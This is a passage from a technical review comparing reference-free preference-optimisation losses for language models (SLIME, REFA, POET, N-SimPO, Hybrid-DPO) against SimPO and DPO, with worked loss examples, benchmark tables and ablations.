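| State of the policy | Average, chosen | Average, rejected | SimPO loss | SLIME loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.8 | −1.0 | 1.04 | 1.25 |
| Intended result | −0.6 | −1.8 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Displaced result | −1.8 | −3.0 | 0.22 | 0.80 |

Unlike SimPO's loss, SLIME's is much higher for the displaced result than for the intended one. The penalty on rejected tokens accounts for 0.40 of the difference and the anchor for only 0.12.

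The penalty should also reduce the squeezing effect, which is strongest when training pushes down tokens that are already unlikely. At the start of the example, the penalty cancels the downward push on a rejected token whose probability is about 1.5%, and gives rarer ones a net upward push.

Afanasyev and Iov tested the loss on three small base models. They fine-tuned each model on a third of UltraFeedback, then trained it for one epoch on the preference pairs in the rest. They evaluated the models on MT-Bench, where a judge model marks answers to 80 questions out of ten, and on Arena-Hard. For Arena-Hard, they used answers from Gemma 3's 4B chat model as the baseline, because the usual baseline was too strong for models of this size.

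| Model | Benchmark | Fine-tuned only | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | MT-Bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Arena-Hard | 7.5% | 11.1% | 7.6% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | MT-Bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
| Qwen3 4B | Arena-Hard | 32.1% | 39.0% | 25.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | MT-Bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Arena-Hard | 7.6% | 11.8% | 0.7% | 13.1% |

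SLIME scores higher than SimPO in every comparison. Its advantage over DPO is clear only on MT-Bench, because on Arena-Hard the two methods' error ranges overlap for all three models and DPO scores higher on Llama.

SimPO's score of 0.7% on Gemma looks like a breakdown. Afanasyev and Iov take it as a sign that the chosen answers lost probability, but they report no log-probabilities to confirm this. Poor tuning could also explain the score. Afanasyev and Iov used a target margin of 0.2 for SimPO and a $\beta$ of 0.1 for DPO on every model, while Meng and colleagues' best target margins for SimPO included 0.3 and 1.6.

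The team ran the ablations on Gemma.

| Version of SLIME | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 6.15 | 13.1% |
| Without the anchor on the chosen answer | 5.21 | 11.1% |
| Without the penalty on rejected tokens | 5.74 | 12.1% |
| Without the soft margin | 5.80 | 11.2% |
| Without the hard margin | 5.90 | 12.4% |

Every run used the same random seed, so the table doesn't show how much scores vary by chance. One hint is that changing the exponent $q$ from 2.5 to 2.0 or 3.0 lowered the MT-Bench score to 5.76 and 5.66 respectively, drops as large as those from removing the rejected-token penalty or either margin. Only the anchor's contribution is clearly larger, and without it SLIME scores about the same as DPO on MT-Bench. Preference training also lasted only one epoch, so the results don't show whether SLIME would prevent a decline in longer runs.

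### REFA and the early-ending shortcut

*REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) argues that SimPO's length normalisation creates an incentive to end poor answers early. A model usually becomes more certain as an answer goes on, because it has more context to predict from. The team found that longer answers in UltraFeedback had higher average log-probabilities per token under Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Shortening a rejected answer can therefore lower its average, which reduces the loss.

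For example, suppose a rejected answer has 100 tokens. The first 20 have an average log-probability of −1.5 and the other 80 average −0.5, so the whole answer averages −0.7. The chosen answer averages −0.8. With $\beta$ at 2 and $\gamma$ at 1, SimPO's loss is 1.46. If the rejected answer stopped after 20 tokens, its average would be −1.5 and the loss would fall to 0.51, although the model would have learned nothing about why the answer was poor.

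The argument has a gap in offline training, where the rejected answers are fixed text, so the model can change the probabilities of their tokens but cannot shorten them. When training lowers the probability of the next token in a rejected answer, some of that probability may go to the end-of-text token, and the model may then stop early when it writes something similar. The shortcut is more direct when the model writes new training answers in each round, because the shorter answers then enter the data.

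REFA responds with a penalty on the end-of-text token. It also uses several good answers $Y^+$ and several bad ones $Y^-$ for each prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{REFA}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{y \in Y^+} e^{\beta a(y)}}{\sum_{y \in Y^+} e^{\beta a(y)} + \gamma \sum_{y \in Y^-} e^{\beta a(y)}} + \lambda \sum_{y} P_\theta(\text{end at } |y|)\,\big(L_{\max} - |y|\big)$$

$L_{\max}$ is the length of the longest answer to that prompt. With one good and one bad answer, the first part is exactly SimPO's loss with a target margin of $\log \gamma$. The second part penalises the model for giving the end-of-text token a high probability where a shorter answer stops.

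This penalty is small, but it acts on a single token. Take a 200-token answer to a prompt whose longest answer has 500 tokens. With $\lambda$ at 0.00005 and an end probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.0135, and its gradient with respect to the end token's log-probability is also 0.0135. In an ordinary pair with $\beta$ at 3 and a weight of one half, the preference loss's gradient with respect to each token's log-probability in that answer is only 0.0075 in magnitude.

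The penalty applies to good answers as well as bad ones, so it also discourages the model from stopping after a short but complete answer. Raising $\lambda$ made the answers longer, and moderate values gave the best results. Too strong a penalty could bring back the failure to stop that Lai and colleagues saw after DPO.

The next table compares REFA with SimPO. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled.

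| Set-up | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | AlpacaEval 2, REFA | Arena-Hard, SimPO | Arena-Hard, REFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 21.5% | 22.8% | 16.6% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3-Base | 22.0% | 25.6% | 23.4% | 25.4% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 32.1% | 32.5% | 21.0% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 44.7% | 49.7% | 33.8% | 44.7% |

These gains don't show how much the end-token penalty contributes. Gupta and colleagues copied SimPO's scores from its original paper, and in the Instruct set-ups REFA also had better labels from a newer reward model and four answers per prompt instead of two. When Meng and colleagues used a stronger reward model with SimPO, it reached 53.7% on AlpacaEval 2 from the same Llama model. That is higher than both REFA's 49.7% and the 52.2% REFA reached after three rounds of fresh data.

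SimPO's answers have been shorter than DPO's in some comparisons and longer in others, so it is unclear whether SimPO generally shortens answers.

The end token is useful for controlling length even if the shortcut is uncommon. A second version of the penalty rewards the model for stopping where the training answers stop, which shortens its text. A third version sets a length budget, discouraging the model from stopping before it and encouraging it to stop after. With budgets from 128 to 512 tokens, increasing the penalty moved average lengths towards the budget, but enforcing the budget too strictly lowered the win rate.

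### POET

An early mistake can spoil the rest of an answer, because the model generates each token based on the ones before it. But DPO and SimPO weight every token in an answer equally. In a 500-token answer, the first 20 tokens make up only 4% of the terms in SimPO's average.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, change the data and leave the loss alone. Their method, POET, cuts the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one:

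$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{POET}}(y_w, y_l) = \mathcal{L}\big(y_{w,\le k},\; y_{l,\le k}\big), \qquad k = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ can be the DPO or the SimPO loss. For DPO, the team proves that preferences between equal-length beginnings lead to the same optimal policy as preferences between whole answers, if each beginning's value includes what the best continuation would add. Real labels are for whole answers, so the method also needs the better answer to have the better beginning.

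To check this, Xiao and colleagues had a model complete each shortened answer and used a reward model to compare the result with the other answer in the pair. The original order stayed the same in 91.4% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The judge was DeepSeek-V3, so these scores are not comparable with those in earlier tables.

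| Set-up | DPO | DPO with POET | SimPO | SimPO with POET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 12.9% | 24.7% | 20.0% | 24.2% |
| Llama-3-Base | 16.9% | 28.4% | 28.0% | 33.8% |

DPO gained almost 12 points in both set-ups, while SimPO gained four to six. On Llama 3 Instruct, DPO gained only 4.5 points and SimPO 2.0. DPO's Arena-Hard score on that model fell from 36.3% to 29.1%, perhaps because its answers became about a fifth shorter.

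POET also reversed SimPO's losses on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. SimPO had lowered Mistral-Base's score from 34.3% to 30.2% and Llama-3-Base's from 50.8% to 49.0%. With POET, the scores were 34.5% and 54.2%.

The emphasis on early tokens doesn't fully explain these gains. On Mistral-Base, Xiao and colleagues also tried keeping the first half of each answer, which focuses training on early tokens but leaves the two answers unequal in length. DPO rose only to 17.2%, and SimPO fell to 17.0%. An older method, SamPO, corrects for length by scoring a random subset of tokens from anywhere in the answers. It brought DPO to 22.4%, most of the way to POET's result, but left SimPO at 19.6%. DPO therefore seems to benefit mainly from removing its length bias. SimPO, which already normalises for length, improved only when the answers had equal lengths and training used their beginnings.

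POET lowered SimPO's score by 2.8 points on Llama 3 Instruct pairs labelled by a weaker reward model. Truncation preserved the order of the answers in 93.8% of those pairs, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to the other 6%. But it preserved the order in only 91.4% of the Mistral-Base pairs, where POET raised SimPO's score by four points, so something else must also matter. They also found that the chosen and rejected answers in the weakly labelled pairs differed little in quality. They warn against using POET where the end of an answer decides its quality, as with the final result of a mathematics problem.

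Adding POET to DPO raised the share of safe replies in a separate test on harmful requests from 45.2% to 82.1% for Mistral-Base and from 78.3% to 87.3% for Llama-3-Base. This fits the method well, because a refusal usually differs from a compliant answer in its first few words. The team did not report this test for SimPO.

### Bringing the reference back for some pairs

Im and colleagues also extended SimPO with their penalty on changes in the pair's total probability. The resulting loss, N-SimPO, needs reference scores again. In the SLIME example, with the starting policy as the reference and $\lambda$ at 0.1, the penalty adds 0.002 to SimPO's loss for the intended result and 0.18 for the displaced one. During training on UltraFeedback, the chosen answers stayed about as likely as under plain SimPO, while the rejected answers became much less likely.

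In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) start from DPO instead and remove the reference model's influence only where it misleads. (A different team described gradient entanglement.) DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(-\beta(M_\theta - M_{\mathrm{ref}}))$, where $M_\theta$ is the policy's log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and $M_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same difference under the reference model.

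When $M_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is negative, training can stall while the policy still favours the rejected answer, as Yang and colleagues warned. If $\beta$ is 1, $M_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is −3 and training has raised $M_\theta$ to −1, the pair's weight has already dropped to 0.12. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. Their method, Hybrid-DPO, treats the reference model as neutral on such pairs:

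$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big(M_\theta - \max(0,\, M_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\Big)\Big]$$

In the example, the weight becomes 0.73, so training continues to correct the ranking. When the reference model already favours the chosen answer, the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO.

This safeguard is still needed with a better reference model. Yuan and colleagues found that even a model already trained with SimPO favoured the rejected answer in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs. But they compare summed log-probabilities, which tend to be lower for longer answers, so some of the 45% may be pairs where the chosen answer is just longer. On those pairs, Hybrid-DPO pushes the model towards long text.

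| Set-up | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | AlpacaEval 2, Hybrid-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 22.6% | 27.3% | 32.8% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 35.1% | 38.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3-Base | 24.3% | 30.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.9% | 46.0% | 49.5% |

These length-controlled scores include the effect of two additions to the method. The reference model had already been trained with SimPO, and the loss subtracted a further margin of 10 from $M_\theta$. Without these additions, the average of the raw and length-controlled win rates across the two Llama set-ups fell by 4.2 points, to 4.7 points above DPO and almost level with SimPO. Ignoring a misleading reference therefore seems to achieve about as much as removing the reference model, while the lead over SimPO comes from the additions. In Mistral-Instruct, the raw win rate was 47.9%, nine points above the length-controlled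 one, which suggests that the answers had become long.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that wrong labels are a danger for Hybrid-DPO. If an annotator picked the worse answer but the reference model ranks the two correctly, DPO gives the pair a low weight, which limits the damage. Hybrid-DPO removes that protection, so it is more exposed to what Rashidinejad and Tian call Type II reward hacking.

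### How much of SimPO's simplicity survives

The table counts the coefficients in each loss, leaving out the learning rate.

| Method | Coefficients | Reference model during training? | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | Yes | None |
| SimPO | 2 | No | None |
| SimPO with POET | 2 | No | Shortened answers |
| REFA | 3 | No | Several scored answers per prompt |
| N-SimPO | 3 | Yes | None |
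| SLIME | 7 | No | None |
| Hybrid-DPO | 1, or 2 with the extra margin | Yes | A SimPO-trained reference for the best results |

SLIME, REFA and POET keep SimPO's reduction in computation. REFA took 17% less time and used 10% less memory than a related method with a reference model, which is close to SimPO's reduction relative to DPO. Li and colleagues propose countering vocabulary collapse by penalising a shared shift in the hidden states. They measure that shift against the base model, which brings back a reference in another form.

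Reference-free objectives can take longer to tune than DPO. In *IRPO*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) estimated that a full search on one Llama set-up took 6 hours for DPO, with three settings, and 27 hours for SimPO, with 18, even though each SimPO run was a quarter faster. Testing every combination of three values for SLIME's seven coefficients would take 2,187 runs. Afanasyev and Iov avoided such a search by using the same values for all three models, but they tested only models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on one dataset.

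Removing coefficients can also hurt quality. Jang and colleagues replaced SimPO's target margin with one set by a second model, trained to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. This left only $\beta$ to tune and cut the search to 11 hours. With length normalisation, the method beat SimPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 in one of four set-ups and trailed it by two to five points in the other three. SimPER, which has no coefficients, trailed SimPO by six to nine points in the same comparison.

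POET adds no coefficients, but it does nothing to stop both answers from losing probability together. The simplest remedy is an NLL term. Adding one to SimPO gives it three coefficients, or two if the NLL weight replaces the target margin, as in the basic version of Rashidinejad and Tian's POWER. SLIME's ablations also suggest that this term is the most valuable of its additions, so the other six coefficients are hard to justify on the present evidence.
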